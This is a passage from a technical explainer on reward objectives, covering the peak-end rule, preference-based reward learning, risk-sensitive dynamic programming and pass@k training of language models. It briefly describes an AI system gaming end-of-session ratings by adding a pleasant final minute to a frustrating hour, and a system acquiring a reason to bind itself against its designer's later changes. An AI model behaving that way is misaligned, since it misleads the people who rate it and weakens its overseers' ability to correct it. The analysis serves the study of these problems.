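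Velleman's argument doesn't support the cold-water choice either. He doesn't discuss the experiment, but he rejects any rule that computes value from momentary amounts, and the peak-end rule does this too. Half a minute of slightly warmer water also doesn't redeem the first minute in the way an election victory redeems years of effort. And he holds that being well off at each moment matters in its own right, which counts against the extra pain. So he could agree that choosing the long trial was a mistake and still accept a preference for the rising run in the order pair, if what happens in that run gives a reason for it.

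Velleman leaves open whether an even life is better. He says people may have reason to prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment, or the reverse, and notes that the economist Amartya Sen favours equal well-being across the moments of a life.

Critics have questioned whether the conditions for using a total hold in practice. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 reply, argues that it may be hard to find episodes whose value doesn't depend on the others they are combined with, or scores that capture everything relevant about a moment. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev also sees philosophical problems with ignoring order, and considers what would follow from using remembered experience as the basis instead.

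Broome (1996), in *More pain or less*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if patients will then judge it less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. A company that trains an AI system on ratings given at the end of each session faces a similar choice. The system could raise its ratings by adding a pleasant last minute to a frustrating hour instead of shortening the hour.

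Remembering an experience more favourably can have real benefits, such as making a patient more willing to return for a test that could save their life. A total can include these benefits if it also covers the later period, but the designer has to estimate them instead of assuming that a higher rating proves they exist.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Many AI systems learn their rewards from people's choices between pairs of runs, or between short clips of runs. The learner looks for step rewards that would explain the choices, which requires a model of how people choose. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare totals, with some random error. If the first clip has a total reward of G₁ and the second G₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

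1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most later work makes the same assumption. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that this requires people to judge each step independently and then add up the results accurately, with equal weights.

In the cold-water study, the long trial consists of the short trial plus 30 seconds of milder pain, so in this model the totals differ by the reward for those 30 seconds. That reward must be log(22/10), or about +0.79, to fit the fact that 22 of 32 people chose the long trial. The learner would therefore assign a positive reward to mild pain, and a system that maximised the learned total would keep the hand in the water for as long as possible.

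Researchers often avoid this by showing clips of equal length. But then adding the same constant to every step reward doesn't change the predicted choices, so the zero point can't be inferred from people's choices. If the system can affect the length of its runs, the designer has to set the zero point some other way.

This model cannot learn a preference about order when both runs contain the same states. The rising and falling runs have equal totals whatever reward each state gets, so the model treats a consistent preference for the rising run as chance. It can learn a preference for evenness if some choice of rewards for the states explains it, such as one that makes a good state worth less than twice a mediocre one.

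To reduce the peak-end effect, the 2021 tree-structured study played its videos in an endless loop and set no time limit, so people could review every part. This may help people remember the whole clip, but someone who remembers a clip perfectly can still judge it by something other than its total.

#### Judging a clip by where it leads

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by Knox and colleagues, tested the sum assumption on human choices. It found that when pairs of clips had the same difference in totals, the values of the first and last states still influenced which clip people preferred. A state's value is the best total that a system could earn from there on.

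Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and two clips begin ten moves from a goal. One shows three moves towards it and the other three moves away. Both total −3, so the sum model predicts an even split, but most people would presumably prefer the clip that gets closer. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When moves have certain results, this is

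value of the first state − (total of the clip + value of the last state).

The move towards the goal has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0, and the move away has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6.

When people seem to give the end of a clip extra weight, they may instead be treating it as a sign of what comes next, which is sensible if the run continues. The peak-end rule describes judgements of episodes that are already over, where no such forecast is needed. A designer who sees a strong effect of the last state can tell the two explanations apart by repeating the question with runs that really end there.

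Treating preferences based on regret as if they were based on total reward is sometimes harmless. The change in value from the first state to the last works like the potential in potential-based shaping, so a learner may fit a reward of 0 for each move towards the goal and −2 for each move away. The best policy is still to go straight to the goal. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether the same constant has been added to every reward. If that constant is more than 1, walking back and forth earns a positive total.

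#### Letting the weight of a step depend on the run

The Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the assumption that every step counts equally. It compares weighted sums,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T,

where a neural network works out the weights from the whole clip. A person who follows the peak-end rule would correspond to weights of one half on the most intense step and one half on the last. Unlike the weights in Cheng and colleagues' fixed formula, the network's weights come from people's choices.

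Weights like these can describe duration neglect and a dislike of bad moments, so they help in studying how people judge. They do not show which of those tendencies a user would endorse. If a model learns that people ignore the middle of a run, a designer who maximises the model's score will get a system that also neglects it.

#### Recent tests and alternatives

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human feedback by comparing whole runs instead of short clips, because labels based on the clips' totals don't match human judgements. If two runs start in the same state and both actually terminate, their starting states have equal value and so do their final states, so comparing the runs' regret is equivalent to comparing their totals. However, a single choice between two long runs gives little information about which steps were responsible.

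*SP3O* also uses clips, but its model of preferences falls between the sum and regret models. The regret model assumes that people know, or can estimate, how each action compares with the best available one, which is doubtful in complicated environments. *SP3O* assumes only that people understand how the situation tends to develop under the policy they are watching, which they can learn from the clips.

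*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to make people's choices fit the model. Its experiments included training people and changing the question they answered. The researchers then learned rewards from the choices under both the sum model and the regret model. Adding synthetic comparisons to the human ones made the sum model lead to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset. Some of the sum model's weakness therefore seems to come from which pairs people see, and a designer can choose better pairs without changing the model or the people.

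## Checking that the objective can be optimised

A designer who has chosen a summary still needs a method that finds the policy with the highest score. If the method doesn't suit the summary, the program usually runs without an error and returns a policy that is best for a different objective. The early method that swapped the expectation and the maximum failed this way.

### Why a total can be solved backwards

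For a discounted total, dynamic programming starts at the last step, where the value of a state is the best expected reward available there. It then works back towards the start with the rule

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. This saves an enormous amount of work. In a task with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, a policy has to settle 200 choices, so there are 5²⁰⁰ possible policies, or roughly 10¹⁴⁰. The backward calculation finds the best one by comparing five numbers for each of the 200 choices.

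The shortcut relies on two properties of the expected total:

- *Translation*: rewards already collected don't affect the choice. If one future is better than another, adding 8 to both leaves it better.
- *Independence*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions: improving the plan for one next state improves the whole, whatever would have happened in the others.

Marthe and colleagues proved that every criterion that can be optimised exactly in this way has both properties. They also showed that, in problems with a fixed horizon and no discounting, the only such criteria are the expected return, the exponential criterion, and criteria that always rank policies in the same order as one of these. The theorem assumes that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the score only slightly. The median return breaks that assumption, but it still can't be optimised exactly in this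 way because it fails independence.

The proof first uses independence to narrow the candidates to expected utilities, E[u(G)], where G is the return and u is some function of it. Translation then rules out almost every u. For example, if u is the square root, a sure return of 4 ranks above an even chance of 0 or 15 (2 against 1.94). Adding 100 to every return reverses the ranking (10.20 against 10.36). If u is exponential, the ranking stays the same, because exp(λ(100 + G)) equals exp(100λ) × exp(λG), so adding 100 multiplies every option's average by the same factor.

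Discounting causes a problem even for the exponential criterion, because shrinking the returns still to come has the same effect as moving λ towards 0. At γ = 0.9, a λ of −0.05 is effectively about −0.006 after 20 steps, so the system becomes less cautious as the run goes on. Chung and Sobel's 1987 method handles this by changing the criterion at every step, but the best action in a state then also depends on the time step.

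Some learning programs estimate the whole distribution of returns from each state. Marthe and colleagues proved that this extra information doesn't let them optimise more criteria. A program that always picks the action with the best CVaR (the mean of the worst returns) for the rest of the run may therefore miss the policy with the best CVaR for the whole run. Estimating the distribution can still be useful, since in some experiments programs that did so learned faster or earned a higher expected return.

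### Evaluating a criterion is easier than optimising it

The limit applies to finding the best policy. Calculating a criterion for a policy that somebody has already fixed is often much easier, and the return variance is an example. The program stores two numbers for each state, the expected return m and the expected squared return q, and updates them together:

- m(s) = E[r + m(s′)]
- q(s) = E[r² + 2r × m(s′) + q(s′)]

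The variance is q − m², where m is the expected score and q is the expected squared score. Suppose a run starts with a coin toss. Heads ends the run with a score of 200, and tails leads to a gamble that ends it with 20 or 100 at even odds. At the gamble, m is 60 and q is 5,200, so the variance is 1,600. At the start, m is 130 and q is 22,600, so the variance is 5,700.

For CVaR, nobody knows a short list of numbers that can be updated like this. A program can approximate it by storing N representative returns for each state. Marthe and colleagues bound the resulting error in CVaR at level α by

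H² × Δ / (2Nα),

where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of a single reward. For 70 steps with rewards of 0 or 1, N = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the bound is 24.5 on a scale from 0 to 70, which is too loose to be of much use. The errors they measured on a task like this grew with H at the predicted rate, but were smaller by a roughly constant factor. A designer who can run the finished system many times can also estimate the variance or CVaR directly from its returns. Neither calculation finds a better policy.

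### Adding the running total to the state

Suppose the goal is a total of at least 10, and the last choice is between a sure 2 and an even chance of 8 or nothing. A system with 8 in hand should take the sure 2. With 2 in hand, the sure 2 is certain to fail, so it should gamble. If both totals are equally likely when the system reaches the choice, its chances of success are:

| Rule for the last choice | With 8 in hand | With 2 in hand | Overall |
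| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the sure 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always gamble | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Let the choice depend on the total | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A system that doesn't know how much reward it has already collected can't do better than 50%, even if it picks between the two options at random. The translation property fails here because that amount changes which option is better.

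The remedy is to include the running total in the state, so that "last choice with 8 in hand" and "last choice with 2 in hand" are different states. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this total the *stock* and shows that including it lets dynamic programming optimise any expected utility of the return when the horizon is fixed and there is no discounting.

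This class is much wider than the two criteria in Marthe and colleagues' theorem, but the results are consistent because the theorem covers only policies that see just the original state. When the state includes the running total, the score u(G) depends only on the final state, so a program can split it into ordinary per-step rewards, each equal to u(new total) − u(old total). In the example, the system receives 1 when its total reaches 10 and would lose 1 if the total fell below 10 again. Dynamic programming still maximises an expected total, but in a larger problem. Marthe and colleagues make the same point and add that the larger problem takes far more computation. For whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, an eight-step run has 81 possible totals, so the number of states can grow up to 81-fold. If rewards can take any value, the program has to approximate.

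The system's designer can also choose the starting stock, so one trained system can serve several goals. If the objective is to end with a stock as close to 0 as possible and each apple adds 1, a system that starts at −3 collects three apples and one that starts at −2 collects two. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single program this way to play the video game Pong, and it could reach various specific scores on request.

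CVaR fits the method too, with one extra search. For any target b, let the shortfall be max(0, b − G). Then

CVaR at level α = the largest value, over all b, of b − E[shortfall]/α.

For the earlier gamble that returns 60 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the best target at α = 0.5 is 60. The average shortfall is 6, so CVaR is 60 − 6/0.5 = 48. For a fixed target b, only an expected utility has to be optimised, and dynamic programming can do this if the state includes the total. The program then tries a range of targets and keeps the best. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that evenly spaced targets can achieve any accuracy the designer wants, provided the range is wide enough. The designer has to judge how wide that is in each case.

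#### Where the running total is not enough

Endless discounted runs need more care. Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait and earn nothing, and its goal is to maximise the chance of a positive return. Taking the reward now guarantees success, but so does taking it one step later. If the system evaluates waiting as if it will take the reward at the next step, the two choices tie every time, and it may wait for ever. Maximising the expected discounted total avoids this problem, because each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee for endless runs to criteria that change with the return at a bounded rate, without jumps. This includes the average shortfall below a target but not the chance of clearing a threshold, because a tiny change in return can turn failure into success.

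The running total also doesn't help when a criterion fails independence. Suppose a designer wants half of all runs to return 0 and the other half 1, perhaps to test another system on varied cases. Each run starts with a coin toss, and the system then chooses its return. Considering either toss result on its own, 0 and 1 are equally good choices, but the plan as a whole is right only if the system chooses differently after heads than after tails. The value of a choice after heads therefore depends on what the system would have done after tails, and the running total can't show this because it is 0 in both cases.

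### Two ways to handle a summary within the run

The running total works for criteria that depend on the return. If the objective summarises each run differently, such as by its mean or minimum, the program has to store different numbers, and researchers disagree about where to store them.

Nägele and colleagues add a memory of past rewards to the state and, at each step, reward the system with the change in the summary. Any standard method can then maximise the total of these new rewards, even when outcomes are partly random. For a maximum or minimum, the memory only needs to hold the highest or lowest reward so far. The Sharpe ratio (mean over standard deviation) needs three stored numbers: the mean reward so far, the mean of the squared rewards and the number of steps. Storing every reward works for any summary, but the memory then grows with the run.

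Memory helps in their two-step task, which has a random first reward and a choice between a gamble and a certain 0. Their method reaches an expected minimum of −0.15, against −0.5 for an older method by Cui and Yu that ignores past rewards. Only part of this gap comes from memory, because always gambling, which needs no memory, would score −0.2. The older method rejects the gamble because it appears to count the ended state as a reward of 0, so a good result of 1 becomes 0 and the gamble looks worse than it is.

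Tang and colleagues instead summarise the rewards still to come. For a mean, for example, their program stores the count and sum of future rewards. This leaves the state and the rewards unchanged, and it gives the exact score when the policy is fixed and nothing is random. The method doesn't cover summaries that need the whole list of rewards, such as the median.

Choosing actions this way is reliable only if the better of two futures stays better after any earlier reward, which the mean does not guarantee. A future with a single 7 has a higher mean than one with four 6s, but after a first step worth 1, the means are 4 and 5, so the order reverses. A program that kept only the future with the highest mean would have discarded the four 6s, even though they give the higher overall mean. Nägele and colleagues' memory avoids this but makes the state larger.

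When rewards depend on chance, the statistics are random too, and storing only their averages can give the wrong variance. Under the earlier Coin policy, whose eight rewards are all 10 or all 0, the average count is 8, the average sum is 40 and the average sum of squares is 400. The variance calculated from these averages is 400/8 − (40/8)² = 25, which is the reward volatility (the variance pooled over all runs), but the variance within every run is 0. Tang and colleagues avoid this mistake by extending their equations to whole distributions of statistics. They recognise that a summary of expected rewards differs from the expected summary, and they leave a full investigation of the random case, including whether learning converges, to future work.

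### A plan that the system doesn't keep

Some criteria make a system abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. In the earlier coin example, heads gives a return of 200. On tails, the system can now choose between a guaranteed 50 and the gamble on 20 or 100. The objective is the mean return minus 0.01 times the return variance.

| Choice after tails | Score before the coin toss | Score once the choice is reached |
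| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure 50 | 125 − 56.25 = 68.75 | 50 |
| Gamble on 20 or 100 | 130 − 57 = 73 | 60 − 16 = 44 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to gamble if the coin lands tails, but once it has landed tails, the sure 50 scores higher under the same objective. The running total doesn't resolve this conflict, because it is 0 when the choice is made under either plan.

The calculation changes because the 200 counts only before the toss. At that point, part of the variance comes from the gap between heads and tails. The gamble raises the average after tails from 50 to 60, which brings it closer to 200 and removes 725 of that variance. The gamble's own randomness adds 800, so the total variance rises by only 75, a small increase in exchange for a higher mean. After tails, the 200 is no longer possible, so narrowing the gap no longer offsets any of the gamble's variance, and the full 1,600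 counts.

A variance penalty can make deliberate losses optimal, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose a fair coin toss pays 200 or 0, the system can throw away part of its winnings, and a plan's score is its mean payoff minus one hundredth of the variance. Before the toss, the plan to keep everything scores 100 − 100 = 0. The plan to throw away 100 after a win scores 50 − 25 = 25, the highest score possible. A system that planned again after winning would keep all 200.

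#### Commit, re-plan or change the criterion

One response is to commit to the plan made at the start. A trained policy does this by default if training scores whole runs from the start and nobody retrains it halfway. Commitment gives the highest score as judged before the toss, which suits an owner who will judge many runs together. It also obliges the system to gamble, or to destroy its winnings, even when doing so scores worse under the objective applied at that moment.

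The system can instead re-plan at each choice. It then takes the sure 50 after tails and scores 68.75 by the original measure, although 73 was available. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to bind itself in advance, since giving up 2 before the toss to make the gamble compulsory would still score 71. A designer who wants to be able to change a system's plans later may not want it to have such a reason.

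The remaining response is to apply the criterion step by step. The program scores the last choice, treats that score as if it were a certain payment, and moves back a step. After tails, the sure 50 scores 50 and the gamble scores 44, so the system takes the sure 50, and the start is then worth 68.75. The system keeps to its plan because it uses the same comparison in planning and in acting. But the resulting number no longer describes the distribution of returns. If the system gambles after tails, the step-by-step score is 61.2, while the mean of the returns minus 0.01 times their variance is 73.

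The difference can become extreme over many steps. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of losing 1. CVaR at α = 0.1 for the whole run is about −2.85. Applying CVaR step by step assumes a loss at every step and gives −10, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. An owner who asked about the worst tenth of runs would get a far more cautious system than they wanted.

The undiscounted exponential criterion avoids this conflict. Applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it to the whole run, which is why Marthe and colleagues' theorem does not rule it out. This is a strong argument for the criterion if a designer wants a system that is cautious and keeps to its plans, though the designer must still choose λ.

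### Finding the best mean-variance plan

An owner who accepts commitment still needs a way to compute the plan. Mannor and Tsitsiklis asked whether any policy reaches a given mean return while keeping the variance below a given limit. They proved that answering this is *NP-hard* in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

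Their proof turns a well-known puzzle into a small decision problem. With probability one half, the run ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the system goes through a list of numbers, such as 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and chooses to gain or lose each one. The variance is 0 only if this second case also returns exactly 0, so the system has to split the list into two groups with equal sums, such as 7 + 11 and 4 + 5 + 9. For long lists of very large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to find such a split or show that none exists.

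The result is less discouraging for ordinary rewards. Adding the running total to the state makes the state larger but the search for a policy easier. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give methods for this case whose running time grows with the size of the rewards, so small whole-number rewards are manageable. If the policy can use only the time and the original state, the problem stays hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1.

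A strict limit on variance can also make random choices useful. Suppose one action always returns 0, another has a mean and variance of 1, and the variance limit is 0.5. Always choosing the second action breaks the limit, but choosing it 29% of the time and the first action otherwise keeps the variance just below 0.5 and raises the mean from 0 to 0.29. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) proves that a policy never needs to randomise when the objective penalises variance instead of limiting it.

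Xia and Yu also give a practical method for the penalty. The average squared distance of the return from a target y is smallest when y is the mean return, and it then equals the variance. So the program can fix y, find the policy that maximises

E[G − λ(G − y)²],

set y to that policy's mean, and repeat until nothing changes. With y fixed, the criterion is an expected utility, which the running total makes solvable. In the coin example, the gamble is the better choice whenever y is above 85. Starting from y = 60, the program picks the sure 50, whose plan has a mean of 125. With y = 125 it switches to the gamble, moves y to 130 and stops there. A committed system keeps this target after tails, whereas re-planning would set a new one.

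The method can stop at a policy that is not the best. In the earlier choice between the sure 40 and the gamble on 60 or 0, with λ = 0.03, the gamble is better, scoring 44.3 against 40. But if the program starts at y = 40, the gamble scores only 38.4, so the program takes the sure 40 and stays there. If it starts at y = 54, it chooses the gamble. Xia and Yu prove that their method always reaches a local optimum of this kind, and that it reaches the best policy overall under an extra condition, which a standard problem of investing over several periods satisfies. In their tests, it found the best policy overall for that problem and for a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory. Since y is a single number, a designer can guard against this by starting from many values.

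Xia and Yu describe a different method, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz used in 2025. It replaces the state with the probability distribution over all states the system might be in. In the coin example, the new state records that half the runs have 200 and half face the choice, so the 200 stays in the calculation and the plan stays consistent. But this state has so many dimensions that exact computation becomes impractical.

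### What the portfolio test can show

Investment gives the most direct comparison of these methods, because the Sharpe ratio is neither a total nor an expected utility of the return. In the portfolio test by Tang and colleagues, their own method and Nägele and colleagues' method optimise the exact ratio, while the older one adds up an approximate reward for each step. The spread over the five training seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting conditions) was wide for all three:

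| Method | Mean Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Nägele and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Older approximation | 0.29 | 1.22 |

The lead of 0.64 over Nägele and colleagues' method has a standard error of about 0.54. If the seeds are independent and the ratios roughly follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.9. The interval for the lead over the older approximation runs from about −0.8 to 2.4. Both intervals include 0, so the test is compatible with a large advantage, no advantage or a modest disadvantage. Detecting a true difference of 0.64 four times out of five would have required nearly 30 seeds for each method. More seeds would not show how the methods perform in another market, because every seed trades through the same price history.

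Nägele and colleagues had earlier used the same trading environment to compare the exact ratio with the older approximation. They trained on ten overlapping periods of five years, with five sets of five seeds. In each set they chose the best system on the following year and tested it on the year after that. Their averages, with the standard deviation between sets, were:

| Years | Exact ratio | Older approximation |
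| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 10.51 ± 1.65 |
| Used to choose the best system | 1.35 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.18 |
| Test | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The training row is the relevant one for judging whether a method can optimise its objective, and the exact ratio has a clear lead there. The lead disappears on later years, which Nägele and colleagues attribute to overfitting, where a system learns patterns peculiar to its training data. A test-year score depends on both optimisation and overfitting, so neither a good nor a poor score establishes whether the optimiser found the best policy. A designer can check the optimiser separately by first trying the method on a problem as small as the coin toss, listing every policy and checking the answer.

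## Repeated attempts by language models: training and testing

A language model can attempt the same task many times with different results, because it picks each word partly at random. Someone who scores several attempts together has to decide whether the best, the typical or the worst one matters. This is a choice of across-run summary, and four are in common use:

- *pass@1*: the chance that a single attempt succeeds;
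- *pass@k*: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds;
- *pass^k*: the chance that all k attempts succeed;
- *max@k*: the expected score of the best of k attempts, for tasks with graded scores.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then pass@1 is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a set of tasks, each measure is the average over the tasks.

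When a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, pass@k is the expected maximum of k scores and pass^k is the expected minimum. Pass^2 therefore equals the mean score minus the Gini deviation.

Suppose one model solves each of two tasks half the time, and another always solves the first task and never the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves each task half the time | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
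| Always solves one, never the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pass@1 doesn't distinguish the two models. The first is better for a programmer who can run four attempts through automatic tests and keep one that passes. The second is better for someone who gives a model the same job every day and wants to know in advance whether it will work.

A high pass@k helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do little harm. Formal theorem proving meets both conditions, because a proof checker can identify a valid proof and reject the others harmlessly. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong person fails the second condition, because it can't withdraw that attempt and submit another.

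### Where the training effort goes

On a single task with only success or failure, the measures never conflict, because raising p raises all of them. They differ in how they share training effort among tasks. The effort a task gets depends on how much the measure rises when p rises slightly, which is the derivative with respect to p:

- pass@1: 1
- pass@k: k(1 − p)^(k−1)
- pass^k: k·p^(k−1)

For k = 8, the weights are:

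| Success rate on the task | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | almost 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1 | almost 0 | 7.5 |

A small improvement in a task's success rate raises pass@8 more than pass@1 if the rate is below about 0.26, and raises pass^8 more than pass@1 if it is above about 0.74. When the model solves a task half the time, a small improvement barely changes pass@8 or pass^8, because at least one success in eight attempts is already almost certain and eight successes are still very unlikely.

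These weights are only part of the calculation, because a success rate that is already close to 0 or 1 is hard to change by training. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that a standard method for pass@1 scales its update on each task by roughly p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Multiplying this factor by the weights above moves the peak to p = 1/9 for pass@8 and p = 8/9 for pass^8. If tasks are otherwise alike, training for the best of eight attempts therefore makes its largest updates on tasks that the model solves about once in nine tries.

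Their analysis also shows that GRPO doesn't quite maximise pass@1, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. With many attempts per task, and leaving aside some limits on the size of its updates, it maximises the average of

2 arcsin(√p).

The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight than pass@1 does, although no one specified this weighting.

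### Training for the best attempt

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a method for training directly on pass@k or max@k. The model makes n attempts at a problem. Each attempt's credit is proportional to how much it raises the best score in a group of k attempts, averaged over all the groups of k, drawn from the n, that contain it.

With four attempts and groups of two, a single correct attempt raises the best score from 0 to 1 in all three of its pairs, so its credit is 1. If two attempts are correct, each gets 2/3, because in one of its three pairs the other attempt is already correct. If three are correct, each gets 1/3, and if all four are correct, each gets 0. A wrong attempt always gets 0.

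When scores are graded, max@k also encourages risk. In a toy problem from the same paper, the system aims at a point on a line and lands near it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Landing at x scores x² if x is between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. For a single attempt, the best aim is about 0.86, and roughly one attempt in twelve lands above 1 and scores zero. If only the best of eight attempts counts, the best aim rises to about 0.97, and more than a third of attempts land above 1.

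Walder and Karkhanis trained two language models on mathematics and coding problems with 16 attempts per problem, and tested them on problems they had held back. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model and subject | pass@1 after training on pass@1 | pass@1 after training on pass@8 | pass@16 after training on pass@1 | pass@16 after training on pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
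| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

Training on pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by about 1.5 to 4 points. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard error below one point, but some results are hard to reconcile. For a fixed model, each extra attempt can add no more to pass@k than the one before. Yet after training on pass@1, Llama's coding score rose by only 0.07 points from one attempt to two, then by 1.77 points from two to four. Sampling noise could explain this if the researchers measured each k on separate attempts, so gaps of a point or two deserve some caution.

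Training on pass@k sometimes raises pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis also used the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that were very hard for these models. Ordinary training stalled, and Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once. With training on pass@8, it solved 84% of them at least once, and its pass@1 on new puzzles was 27% instead of 2%. Llama's pass@1 was 30% instead of 3%. Crediting the best of several attempts probably encourages exploration, because the model is under less pressure to settle early on one way of answering.

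A designer can also change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis began with k = 8 and switched to k = 1 after 1,500 steps. The resulting model's pass@1 was no lower than that of a model trained on pass@1 throughout, and its pass@k was higher for every k above 1 that they tested.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) improves the way the program assigns credit. Under Walder and Karkhanis's method, credits are never negative, so a wrong answer becomes less likely only because other answers become more likely. The updates are right on average but individually noisy. Takashiro and colleagues instead compare the best scores of groups that contain an attempt with those of groups that leave it out. If one of four attempts is correct and k is 2, the correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1/3, so the credits add up to 0.

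They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@256 was 2.4% higher for Llama and 5.2% higher for Qwen than with Walder and Karkhanis's method. On Llama, an indirect measure of the noise in the updates was 77% lower by the end of training. GRPO was still competitive when the test allowed only a few attempts, so a user who asks once or twice has less to gain from the new method.

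### Why single attempts can get worse

Training for pass@k can lower pass@1, even though the two never conflict on a single task, because all tasks share one model. An adjustment that helps with one task can hurt another, and training for pass@k changes which effect dominates.

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on nine easy tasks and 0.1 on a hard one. An adjustment raises the rate on the hard task to 0.2 but lowers it to 0.88 on each easy task. The averages over the ten tasks then change as follows:

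| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| pass@8 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| pass^8 | 38.7% | 32.4% |

The model is still almost certain to solve an easy task at least once in eight attempts, so the loss on easy tasks barely lowers pass@8. Pass^8 falls by more than six points because a small drop in a high success rate makes eight successes in a row much less likely.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. For each task, they calculate how much an adjustment that helps with it would raise or lower average pass@1. They then average these effects, weighting each by k(1 − p)^(k−1). If the weighted average is negative, a small enough step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1.

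They found such conflicts in two language models working on competition mathematics. In one comparison, they kept 86 problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The average effect on pass@1 was positive with equal weights and negative with the pass@k weights. This comparison is more likely to show a conflict because it leaves out all problems of middling difficulty. It also covers only adjustments to the model's last hidden layer.

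In a more direct experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to improve pass@8, in five runs of 500 steps each, and tested it on 500 other problems with 32 attempts at each. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The update directions that would have improved the two measures were almost unrelated at the start and became increasingly opposed during training.

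A larger k makes the imbalance worse if the problems that conflict with the rest are also the hardest. Two sets of problems with the same average success rate can therefore respond differently to the same training. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking the hard problems for conflict beforehand, limiting the weight of any one problem, or training on both measures together. This matters most when a single answer has to be good enough because extra attempts take too long, cost too much or can't be checked reliably.

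### Training for attempts that all succeed

The training experiments by Walder and Karkhanis, Barakat and colleagues, and Takashiro and colleagues all aim at the best attempt. Researchers who study reliability use pass^k, but they use it to test finished agents. Training on pass^k directly would still need little new machinery, because the smallest of several scores is the largest of their negatives with the sign reversed:

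min(g₁, …, g_k) = −max(−g₁, …, −g_k).

A designer could make Walder and Karkhanis's program maximise the expected score of the worst of k attempts by reversing the sign of every score that goes in and every credit that comes out. A failure would then be penalised most when all the other attempts succeeded. With four attempts and groups of two, for example, a lone failure among three successes would get −1, while each of three failures would get −1/3.

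Thrampoulidis and colleagues developed another method with pass@k in mind, but it works with any smooth function F of a task's success rate. The program estimates the success rate from a group of attempts and multiplies each advantage by the slope of F at that rate. If F(p) = p^k, the weight is k·p^(k−1).

With either version, the model would learn almost nothing from hard tasks. At a success rate of 0.1, the pass^8 weight is less than one millionth, so a model that starts out poor would barely improve. A designer could begin with k = 1 and raise it as the model gets better, which reverses Walder and Karkhanis's schedule. Training would still favour tasks the model can nearly do and neglect the rest. This suits an owner who can send difficult work elsewhere, but not one who needs the model to take on harder jobs over time.

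### A test of steadiness

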